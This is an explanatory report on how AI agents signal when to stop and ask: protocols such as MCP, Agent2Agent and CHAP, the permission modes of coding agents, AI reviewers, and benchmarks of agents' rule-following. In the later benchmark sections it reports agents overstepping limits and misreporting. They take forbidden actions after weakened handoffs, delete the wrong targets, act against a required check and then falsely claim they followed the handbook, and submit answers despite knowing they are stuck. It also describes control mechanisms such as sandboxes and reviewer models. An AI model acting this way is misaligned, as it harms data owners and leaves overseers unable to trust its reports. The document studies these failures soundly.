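Much of the social difficulty disappears if only the AI agent has to label its messages. An agent is not embarrassed to send a director a request, and it can fill in three dates every time. But if people write to it in ordinary language, the agent has to work out which kind of act they mean. "We should really clean up the family accounts sometime" is a harmless remark to a colleague, but an agent that took it as a request might start deleting them. One solution is to require an explicit label from people only when they authorize something irreversible. For everything else, the agent could state how it has understood the message and continue unless someone objects. Suchman's concern about records would remain, since managers could also use a log of approvals to see how quickly each employee clicked "yes".

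### What the current standards cover

The most established of the new standards is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It connects AI applications to outside tools and data. For example, an agent can search a customer table through the same kind of interface it uses for a calendar. A year later, Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) called it the "de-facto standard" for this purpose. That is the project's own assessment, but it is consistent with Google designing its Agent2Agent standard to work alongside MCP.

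The Model Context Protocol (MCP) originally had no standard way for a tool to request information from the user. The June 2025 version added one, called "elicitation" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The version of July 28, 2026 changed how elicitation works, and every result is now labeled either "complete" or "input_required", according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Suppose an agent asks a database tool to merge two customer records with different addresses. The tool returns "input_required" with a question about which address to keep. The agent's application gets an answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. The tool then merges the records and returns "complete".

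This gives a tool a standard way to stop and request input, but its developer still decides when it should do so. And "input_required" does not always mean that a person will answer, because the tool can use the same mechanism to request text from the application's own language model.

MCP is also still changing fast. Its November 2025 version included an experimental feature for long-running tasks. Eight months later, after developers had run into problems with the feature, MCP's maintainers moved it out of the core standard and into an optional extension. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the July version as the largest revision since launch. That version also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features, which should make future changes easier to plan for. A team that writes its own protocol on top of MCP is still safer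 not depending on experimental parts.

Agent2Agent is a standard for messages between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and transferred it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. When one agent gives another a task, the task moves through states such as "submitted", "working", "input required", "completed" and "failed". Agents do not have to reveal how they work, so the standard does not rely on their beliefs, as FIPA's did. More than 100 technology companies had announced support by the time of the transfer, but FIPA also had an impressive list of members, so announcements are weak evidence of lasting use.

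The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards body Ecma International published in December 2025 as five standards and a technical report, takes nearly the opposite approach to KQML. It lets agents exchange messages with each other or with people without a shared vocabulary. A generative AI model translates incoming text, images or video into the terms that the receiving system uses. This should help with the dialects that caused problems for KQML, because systems no longer need the same version of a dictionary. But if two models translate "duplicate" differently, each system will receive a message that makes sense, and nothing will trigger an error report.

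### What a valid message leaves open

Suppose the team's coordinating agent finds a records agent whose Agent Card lists "duplicate removal" and sends it the task through Agent2Agent. The records agent reads the customer table through MCP, then returns "input required" and asks whether it may delete 412 records. The coordinating agent says yes, and an hour later the records agent reports the task as "completed". Every message is valid, but the deleted records may still include the plumber's business account.

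One reason is that the messages do not define what the instruction means. Both agents use the word "duplicate", but neither the Agent Card nor the task specifies whether a married couple who share an email address are duplicates. A FIPA message could name a shared dictionary in a separate field, but someone would still have to write an entry covering this case. Meaning can also be lost at each additional agent in the chain.

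Authority is also unclear. Agent2Agent supports authentication, which can prove that the answer came from the team's coordinating agent, but not that the database owner had allowed this agent to approve deletions for her. In the log, the agent's "yes" may look the same as hers. The team's protocol would have to require the approver's name and evidence that she had seen the list. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, a separate proposal, addresses more of this human side.

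Finally, "completed" reflects the agent's own judgment of its work, so an agent that has wrongly deleted 40 records will report the same state as one that has made no mistakes. The Coordinator handled this better, because the person who made a request decided whether it was satisfied. A team could copy this rule by making the list and the deletion separate tasks, with the owner's approval in between.

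The new standards make such a pause easier to build because many tools and agents can now request input in a similar way, but the standards cannot make the owner read the list more carefully.

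## Which named modes do AI agents offer people today?

Makers of coding agents now offer named modes that set when an agent must stop and ask. A user picks a mode from a menu or cycles through them with a key. Researchers labeled ways to share work between people and machines long before these products existed, and they disagreed about how much a label can describe.

### Levels, plays and patterns

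In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person makes every decision and carries it out. At level 10 the computer acts alone and informs people only if it decides to. Neighboring levels can differ a lot. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. If the database owner is in a meeting all afternoon, a level 6 agent deletes a record from each of the 412 suspected pairs, while a level 5 agent waits for approval.

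Critics object that such scales assume a fixed division of labor and treat people and machines as interchangeable, as the National Academies recount. An owner whose agent takes over the matching has less to do, but she now has to judge matches she didn't make. In separate 2018 replies, David Kaber and Mica Endsley argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, help researchers work out how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance, and can change while the work is under way. They add that designers have to decide how much to automate in any case.

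The reply answers the complaint about fixed levels better than the one about interchangeability. Research on levels partly supports the critics on the second point, since people who work with highly automated systems tend to lose track of the situation and do worse when the automation fails. An owner can tell from the level who is in control, but not how well she could take over.

Researchers call automation "adaptable" if the person changes the level of automation and "adaptive" if the system does. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that the few available studies generally favored adaptable automation for workload, performance and users' preferences. But people may be too busy to change the level when they most need to.

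Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based a different approach on the playbooks of sports teams. A coach can call one play by name instead of telling each player where to run. For machines, a play is a template for reaching a particular goal, and the supervisor can restrict it further or leave the details to the machine. A play called "exact matches" might tell the agent to copy the customer table, find pairs with the same name and email address, list them and delete the newer record of each approved pair. The owner could add "skip accounts opened this year". Plays can be combined with modes, which set the agent's authority rather than its task. In "plan only" mode, this play would stop after listing the pairs. Most playbook experiments have involved unmanned vehicles, and in 2022 the National Academies noted that nobody had yet combined playbooks with AI based on deep learning.

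In 2019, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson proposed team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of what each person and agent on a team does and how this changes over time. One pattern might show the agent matching records while the owner does something else, and then both going through the doubtful pairs together. The owner can learn from a mode name what the agent may do at that point, but not that she should keep an hour free for the joint review.

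### The modes of three coding agents

Coding agents, which can run database commands as well as write software, have some of the most thoroughly documented modes. The comparison below covers three of these agents in late 2026. It uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, and Cursor's *Run Modes* for the code editor Cursor. For Cursor's planning mode, it uses a copy of Cursor's page published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

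| Way of working | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without acting | Plan: reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan | Read-only: reads files and answers questions | Plan Mode: researches the code, asks questions and writes a plan |
| Ask first | Manual: asks before most edits, commands and network access | Read-only: asks before edits, commands and network access | Allowlist with an empty list: asks before commands, outside tools and web requests |
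| Act within limits | Accept edits: changes files in the project folder, asks before most other commands | Auto: edits and runs commands in the project folder, asks before going beyond it or online | Allowlist: runs the actions on the user's list, asks about others |
| Act with an AI reviewer | Auto: a second model checks riskier actions | Auto-review: a second agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user | Auto-review: a second model checks calls that are neither on the list nor confined to a sandbox |
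| Act alone | Bypass permissions: almost no prompts | Full access: no sandbox and no prompts | Run Everything: every call runs |

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system blocks a program from reaching certain files or the network. The block still applies if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Anthropic likewise notes that Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

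Agents can still take some actions in planning modes. Codex uses the same read-only setting for planning and for asking first, because the user can approve an edit from within it. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks file edits until the user approves the plan, but the agent may run commands to explore, which a second model reviews by default. Deleting rows from a database is not a file edit, so the second model would have to recognize and block it. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the block on file edits doesn't apply either.

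The modes that let an agent act within limits were designed around files, so they suit customer records poorly. If the records are on a company server, Codex in its Auto preset has to ask before it connects. If they are in a database file inside the project folder, it can delete rows without asking. Accept edits in Claude Code lets the agent move and delete files in the project folder as well as edit them. Cursor has a separate protection that can require approval before the agent deletes a file, even in a mode that would otherwise allow it.

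AI reviewers are the newest of these arrangements, and they have quickly become the normal one. When Anthropic launched auto mode, developers had to switch it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Most sessions now start in it. Cursor recommends its Auto-review as the default. People are interrupted less often when an AI reviews the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in its sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted someone, but the reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7, and only 3 of those rejections ended with a question to the user.

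An AI reviewer is less useful when an instruction has several readings. It checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. A user who wrote "remove the duplicates" did ask for deletions, so the reviewer could reasonably approve deleting the married couple's second account. Auto mode in Claude Code also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This suits a precisely described task, but as we saw in the earlier calculation, one question about what "duplicate" means can be worth more than an hour of review.

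### Who can switch the mode?

In all three products, the user can change the mode, but administrators can limit the choice. For instance, OpenAI describes configuring Codex for its own use to permit only read-only and workspace modes, which rules out full access. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can't start auto or bypass mode, presumably so that downloading someone else's project doesn't loosen the user's permissions.

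The software sometimes switches modes by itself. If Claude Code's reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user. In the older terminology, this makes the product partly adaptive. The switch is toward more caution, but a user who has left for the evening may return to an unanswered question and an unfinished job.

People can also switch modes while answering another question. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the same answer sets the mode the agent uses to carry it out. In Cursor, a checkbox on the prompt to approve a single command could switch the user to Auto-review for all later work. A user complained in the forum thread *Run mode not respected* that the box was already ticked, and Cursor conceded in its reply that this did not make consent clear enough.

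The current mode appears on the screen of whoever is running the agent, which is enough for a programmer working alone. In the records example, though, the people preparing the migration sit at other computers and would not see the mode change.

### Does a label mean the same thing everywhere?

"Default" is probably the least informative label. In Claude Code's settings files, `default` means Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most actions, even though sessions now usually start in auto mode. In Codex, the default permissions allow edits and routine commands in the project folder. A colleague who hears that "the agent is on default" could expect it to ask before every edit or to make edits without asking.

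"Auto" has at least two meanings. In Claude Code, it means that a second model reviews riskier actions. The Auto preset in Codex has no second model, and requests to leave the sandbox go to the user. The Codex mode that resembles Claude Code's auto is called Auto-review. OpenAI has also used the label "full-auto" for a preset with a sandbox and approvals. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this preset from "full access", which has neither.

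Labels with "ask" in them are no more reliable. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language help page, describes an "Ask for approval" mode in which the agent still edits project files and runs routine commands without asking. Claude Code's "Don't ask" sounds like its freest mode but is one of its strictest, because it blocks every action that would otherwise need approval. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the mode formerly called "Act without asking" and now called "Skip all approvals" lets every action through. The extension also has a Manual mode, but its agent asks before every action, not just before most of the consequential ones.

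The large products use "plan" more consistently, for a mode in which the agent investigates and proposes. But a smaller tool, documented in Bernstein's *Permission modes*, ranks "plan" as more permissive than both "auto" and "default" because it enforces fewer of its rules in that mode.

A mode may also fail to cover every agent in the window. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* warns that some guest agents inside its assistant run tools under their own settings, so the assistant's mode doesn't control them. A user who switches the assistant to a cautious mode could reasonably but wrongly expect that mode to apply to these agents too.

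### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

The product modes control what one agent does for one user. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for groups of people and agents who share tasks. Brightbeam AI, the company where all three work, released the protocol as open source in June 2026.

CHAP is built around a "workspace" with a list of members, a set of rules and a log that software can add to but not delete from. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the rules before accepting and recording it. Only seven methods, or commands, are mandatory. One returns the workspace's rules (`workspace.describe`), two let members enter and leave (`participant.join` and `participant.leave`), three create, update and complete a task (`task.create`, `task.update` and `task.complete`), and one reads the log (`audit.read`).

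Everything else comes in eleven optional "profiles". Seven of them concern the work itself:

- Review: people judge an agent's output before anyone uses it.
- Modes: an agent gains autonomy in stages.
- Routing: the workspace decides who gets a task and how closely someone checks the result.
- Whisper: an agent asks a short question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default.
- Handoff: one member passes unfinished work to another.
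- Deliberation: several people decide together, for example by majority or with a veto.
- Control: authorized members pause, cancel or roll back work.

The other four add signed messages, an external record that outsiders can verify, and two ways to prove who a member is.

The customer-records task could run as follows:

1. The agent reads the rules and joins. It learns that the workspace is in trial mode and that the database owner reviews its work.
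2. The owner creates the task "remove duplicate customer records", due on Thursday at noon.
3. The agent whispers a question: do two people who share an email address count as duplicates? The choices are yes and no, and if she doesn't reply by 3 p.m., the answer is no.
4. The agent submits a list of 412 pairs and requests a review.
5. The owner strikes out 12 pairs, including the plumber's two accounts, and gives the reason "home and business".
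6. A program with access to the database deletes one record from each of the other 400 pairs, and the agent marks the task as complete.

In step 5 the owner "overrides" the list, which is one of five review actions. She could also have approved it unchanged, rejected it, abstained (declined to decide), or escalated it to someone with more authority. In ordinary email, an owner who feels unqualified to judge the list looks the same as one who is on vacation, because neither has replied, but here the log would show which it was.

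The log records exactly what each override changed and why. The reviewer can also mark whether she only improved the agent's version or replaced its decision. Shahid and colleagues suggest that many improvements point to an agent that decides well but presents its results badly, while many replacements point to poor judgment. The distinction is fairly clear in their examples, which involve the wording of customer emails, but it is harder to apply to a list. Striking out 12 of 412 pairs could count as a small correction or as 12 reversed decisions, and if two owners chose differently, their statistics would not be comparable.

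The modes profile has three stages. In shadow mode, the workspace records the agent's output but nobody acts on it, so the team could remove the duplicates by hand and compare the results. In trial mode, someone reviews every result before use. In production mode, the team's own policy determines which results need review. The protocol sets no thresholds for moving to the next stage, but the paper's example requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, a limit on the override rate and a person's consent. Shadow mode would be a safe way to collect the 9 or 29 clean runs from the earlier calculation, though it saves no work in the meantime.

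An example policy for production mode bases the amount of review on the agent's confidence in each result. Results below 0.70 get a full review, those from 0.70 up to 0.85 get a spot check, and the rest get little or no review unless the task is critical. But the agent reports this confidence itself, as bidders do in the contract net, and under the protocol the team has to check whether the number is accurate.

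The protocol also governs only what passes through it. If the agent has its own database password, it can delete records without sending any message to the coordinator. To prevent this, the team would have to give the agent read-only access and let only the program in step 6 delete records. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP can't protect against a reviewer who approves without reading.

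CHAP is still a proposal, and its designers label version 0.2 a draft. The public evidence is that two versions of the program, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests. The same project published both, so this doesn't show that an outside company would interpret the rules the same way. The paper's evaluation section lists information that a workspace should provide, such as who delegated a task and whether anyone changed the result, but it reports no findings from workplaces. In October 2026, four months after the release, Shahid still called CHAP "an open proposal" in the Agentic AI Foundation post *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*. Whether people delegate differently with CHAP is still unknown.

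### Guidelines, access rules and levels of autonomy

Linear, which makes project-management software, relies on principles instead of message formats. Under its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*, agents should identify themselves as agents, respond at once when someone calls on them, and step back when told to. They should also show whether they are thinking, waiting for input, working or finished, and final responsibility stays with a person. These states complement a named mode but can't replace it, because a colleague who sees "working" knows that the agent is busy, but not whether it is listing records or deleting them.

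The Personal Agent Protocol (version 0.1) covers agents that act for a company's customers. Companies today usually either block such agents or, often without knowing it, let them do anything the customer could do. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* uses a hotel to illustrate the options in between. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see reservations, and booking a room requires the user's approval. Permission is tied to each action rather than to a general mode, which makes it easier for a stranger to understand. The company decides what to offer agents, and the user decides how much of that to allow.

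*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) updates the old levels. It defines five levels by whether an agent may carry out a task, divide it into parts, start new tasks and change how the team works together. At the first level the agent is a passive tool, and at the second it only makes suggestions. A records agent that deletes pairs from an approved list would be at the third level. It would be at the fourth if it also split the job into exact matches and family accounts and started on both, and at the fifth if it brought in another agent or changed who reviews the list.

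The product modes mostly regulate single actions, such as an edit or a command, and leave these other kinds of authority vague. Hasan and colleagues' framework also makes the level depend on the task, the setting and the way the team collaborates, so the same agent can have different levels on the same day. This responds to the old criticism of fixed levels, but it means nobody can describe an agent with one number. They illustrate the framework with an existing tool for planning software and do not test it on teams.

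Other frameworks start from what people do. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues name levels of autonomy after the user's role, from operator through approver to observer. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents, then asked them to draw their workflow. The resulting workflow has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating instructions for next time. Permission modes mainly affect the middle stages.

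Park and colleagues also cite research that distinguishes four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring during the work and reviewing afterwards. Most of the product modes combine these. Accept edits in Claude Code, for example, is meant for people who prefer to review changes afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works well for text files with a version history, but not for permanent deletions.

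### What a mode has to specify

A stranger can rely on the name of a mode only if a short definition comes with it and the software enforces that definition. For a mode called "delete with approval", the definition would have to cover at least the following:

- Actions: the agent may read the customer table and propose deletions. It may delete a record only if the approved list contains it.
- Scope: this applies to the live table, its copies and any other agent that the records agent calls on.
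- Approval: the database owner or her named deputy approves the list. Another AI model may add comments but may not approve.
- Silence: if nobody replies by the deadline, the agent deletes nothing.
- Unclear cases: the agent asks before it chooses between two readings of the instruction, even if both are technically permitted.
- Switching: only the owner may change the mode, and everyone working on the migration gets a message when she does.
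- Enforcement: the database refuses deletions that are not on the approved list. The definition names any exceptions, such as an administrator's account.
- Report: the agent states how many records it deleted, which pairs it left alone and why.
- Version: the definition has a date, and the team hears about changes before they take effect.

This is too much to fit on a button, but the mode's name can stay short if its definition is one click away. Most of the products above document the first items on the list in detail. They do much less to tell the rest of the team about a mode switch, because they were built for one person.

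Before giving the agent any access, the team can ask two outsiders whether the agent may delete the plumber's second account while the owner is on vacation and her deputy hasn't replied. If the outsiders disagree, the team needs to add a line to the definition that covers this case.

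## Do AI agents keep to the protocols they are given?

A carefully defined mode is of little use if the agent ignores the definition. A protocol requires an agent to ask when an instruction is unclear, stay within the stated rules, and pass on unfinished work intact. An agent may do well at one of these and badly at another, so a team needs a separate result for each rather than a single compliance score. Nearly all the tests below took place in simulated workplaces, and several used models that newer ones now outperform.

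### Asking when an instruction is unclear

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how many seconds count as quick. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which reveals a missing fact only if the agent asks about it specifically. Guessing rarely works, because the researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5 percent of the time without asking.

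In the original tests for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 24 percent. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' HiL-Bench page with about 80 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77. GPT-6 Astra had 65 percent, compared with 10 for GPT-5.4. The ranking lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 percent instead of 24, so the test conditions may have changed somewhat, but a 14-point difference is far too small to explain the improvement.

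These scores still slightly overstate how well the agents would do in practice. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but a team would normally run the agent once. The simulated colleague also answers immediately and always knows the answer, while a real database owner may be busy or unsure.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the quality of the questions. Precision *P* is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall *R* is the share of gaps the agent asks about. The combined score, Ask-F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask questions, also reports both how often its agent asks and how accurately it judges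 when to ask. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether a question was needed for 84 percent of all instructions, vague and clear. Some other methods produced similar rates of asking but quite different accuracy. A team that tests an agent should therefore include some clear instructions and count the unnecessary questions.

The timing of questions also matters. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. A protocol that requires all questions before work begins would therefore miss many gaps. The records agent can't ask about the plumber's two accounts until it has come across them. It should be free to read the table first, as long as it asks before it deletes anything.

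*AppWorld-UL* (July 2026) has 516 tasks in which the agent may have to contact the user to request missing information, report that a task is impossible or seek approval. The best system in the paper succeeded in 48.6 percent of them. Newer models may do better, as they do on HiL-Bench.

### Agents ask about goals more than about rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what happens when different parts of an instruction are unclear. The study tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each of the 48 tasks came in seven versions, one with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. The table shows average results, in percent, for five of the versions.

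| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing rules | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents usually failed to complete the task when they had no clear goal, which a user would notice. Without clear rules, they completed it about as often as before but broke the rules along the way. The last row shows that the agents' own sense of what was off limits rarely kept them from breaking rules nobody had told them. It doesn't show disobedience.

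Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average result under complete instructions. For missing goals, this raised the share of runs that did both from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. For ambiguous rules, the share rose only from 33.7 to 36.8 percent because agents rarely asked about them, probably because they could keep working without a rule but not without a goal.

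Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of the runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. A team that wants its agents to ask more questions may therefore be able to achieve this by changing the harness rather than the model.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the customer-records example. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, many of them deletions, such as removing old branches from a code repository. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target ("the old one", for example, might match several objects), and whether a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible. A program then compared the system before and after each run to find what had changed,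 and checked this against a list of what the agent was supposed to change.

Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent hit a wrong target, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely made agents less likely to act. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the researchers had switched off approval prompts, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday work. The results do suggest a team can't count on an agent to be more careful just because a deletion is permanent.

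### Following rules that are clear

The 98.7 percent in the first row of the table is a good reason to write rules down, but an agent can easily keep to a rule that doesn't get in its way. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes harder tasks, in which the agent can fully reach its goal only by doing something forbidden, such as making a payment without approval or using records under a hold. Everyone who could give approval is away, so the agent can comply only by doing part of the work, stopping and reporting. Many tasks also offer an emergency option whose conditions aren't met. A team could build a similar test by asking the records agent to finish by Thursday while the owner is on vacation.

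Long rulebooks cause a different failure. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that agents often carry out a check the rules require and then act against its result. In one case, an agent told to process an employee's departure should have held the request and escalated it. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 instead revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. The "report" in a team's protocol should therefore come from the database log wherever possible.

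Tests that look only at the result can miss such failures. τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives an agent a written policy and tools for changing orders or bookings. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent succeeds if the final database state is correct and its messages meet certain requirements. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score and found many breaches of procedure. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules prohibited. In 11 other instances, agents did arithmetic themselves instead of using the required calculator. A simple count of violations would give both breaches the same weight, although the first is mostly a formality and the second could lead to a wrong charge.

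Agents can also break a policy because they can't tell that it applies. Suppose the legal department puts a customer's account on hold but records the hold in a system the records agent can't read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models in cases where the relevant facts were missing from the agent's context, and the models violated policy in 90 to 98 percent of the risky cases. Giving the agent access to the list of holds might solve this, but a better-behaved model would not.

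*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that every step can pass its own check while the whole process breaks the policy. If the records agent may delete up to 50 records without approval, it could delete all 412 in nine batches, each within the limit. To prevent this, the team would have to apply the limit to the whole job or have the database keep a running total.

### Do agents break rules when they are also wrong?

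In the earlier calculation, an approval step helped much less when the agent skipped it mainly in wrong runs. None of these benchmarks reports how often agents do this, but the AM-Bench averages allow a rough check. With complete instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0 percent of runs and completed it within the rules in 76.5 percent. The other 0.5 percent broke a rule, which is about 0.6 percent of completed runs. Agents broke a rule in 1.3 percent of all runs, so the remaining 0.8 percent were among the 23 percent that did not complete the task, or about 3.5 percent of those runs. Violations were therefore rare, but five or six times as common in unsuccessful runs.

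With ambiguous rules, the same calculation gives about 53 percent in both groups, so violations no longer cluster in the unsuccessful runs. If agents broke the approval rule at these rates, the required trust in the earlier example would be about 0.72 with complete instructions and 0.86 with ambiguous rules, compared with 0.70 under perfect compliance. The first two figures are approximate because an incomplete run may have reached the five-minute time limit without doing any damage.

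HiL-Bench suggests why an agent might be wrong and still fail to ask. In the database tasks, 76 to 88 percent of the reasoning failures of OpenAI's models came from wrong beliefs. Giving these models a way to ask changed little, because they seldom noticed that anything was missing. By contrast, in 45 percent of what the researchers classified as Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the model recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

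These two patterns call for different rules. If an agent is confidently wrong, "ask if you are unsure" won't make it ask. It needs a rule that doesn't depend on its doubts, such as "ask about every pair with the same email address and different surnames". For an agent that notices a problem and continues, the software could require an answer from the owner before accepting the list.

Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and vice versa, so it probably learned something general about when to ask.

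### How "must" becomes "maybe"

An agent can follow every rule it receives and still do harm if the previous agent passed a rule on badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that a summary must not be sent to a vendor because security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that can follow later and shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

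The handoff still mentions the constraint, but the constraint has lost its force. Sun and colleagues distinguish between whether information remains available and whether it still limits what the next agent may do. They describe a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it, with four fields:

- Stop status: nobody may send the summary yet.
- Prerequisite: the summary needs security approval.
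- Authority: the security reviewer can give it.
- Fallback: until then, the agent may request approval.

"Security approval is still missing" contains only the second field, so a reader may conclude either that the summary has to wait or that somebody should deal with the paperwork eventually.

In every episode, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the blocker, so any loss happened after that. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, and an executing agent chose from a fixed list of actions. The table shows the main results.

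| What happened in the handoff | Blockers weakened (%) | Forbidden actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summary in a format designed to preserve the blocker | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Comparison with an earlier case or exception | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Blocker fitted into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Several rounds of summarizing | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
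| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7 | 60.8 |

A blocker counts as "weakened" if the handoff omitted it, turned it into a caveat or left it for later. Leaving the approval to the next agent, which the researchers call ownership deferral, led to the most forbidden actions, although repeated summarizing weakened more blockers. This is possibly because deferral can look like permission. In one example, an old note seemed to authorize the action, and the handoff didn't say who still had to approve it.

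A forbidden action is therefore a late sign of a bad handoff. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened 25 percent of blockers but caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2 percent of episodes. A team that watches only for forbidden actions would miss the weakened blockers in the light summaries.

Sun and colleagues next tried to repair 64 damaged handoffs and ran each through the executing agent in two ways. Without repair, the agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs and recognized the blocker in 6.2 percent. With all four fields restored, it chose no forbidden actions and recognized the blocker in 99.2 percent. When only the stop status was missing, the agent chose a forbidden action in 7.0 percent of runs, but it chose none when any other single field was missing.

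Another experiment added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Without repair, 81.2 percent of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Adding the prerequisite reduced this only to 73.4 percent, while adding the stop status reduced it to zero. The executing agent needed to be told to stop because it usually did not infer this from the missing prerequisite. The repairs also changed some status settings in the handoff, so the wording alone may not account for the whole effect.

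Instructing the executing agent to check for authorization before acting also helped. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though the handoffs were as damaged as before. Another agent that later reads the same handoff without this instruction could still make the mistake, so it is safer to use both measures.

The high rates partly reflect the study's design. The executing agent couldn't see the full policy, and its instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats. An agent that followed them would ignore a blocker once the handoff presented it as a caveat. The tasks were synthetic, with permissions that never changed, and the conditions were designed to strain the handoff. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini chose no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode chose one in 58.3 percent of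 episodes. Comparing repaired and unrepaired handoffs is more informative than any single rate because the same agent read both.

### Transcript, summary or structured state?

Handoffs also have to convey what the previous agent has done and decided. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared handoff formats with six receiving models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2. One format, a recent transcript, contains the last part of the previous agent's work word for word. Another, structured state, lists relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. For each task, both formats were the same length.

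In 300 tasks, the receiver had to find the code relevant to an unsolved software problem. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of relevant lines the receiver found with the share of the lines it named that were relevant. Structured state raised the score for all six models, by 0.114 to 0.162. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229. The gain was largest when the previous agent had seen the relevant files early on, because the recent transcript no longer mentioned them. Structured state kept 93 percent of the relevant file paths from earlier in the work, compared with 12.6 percent for the recent transcript.

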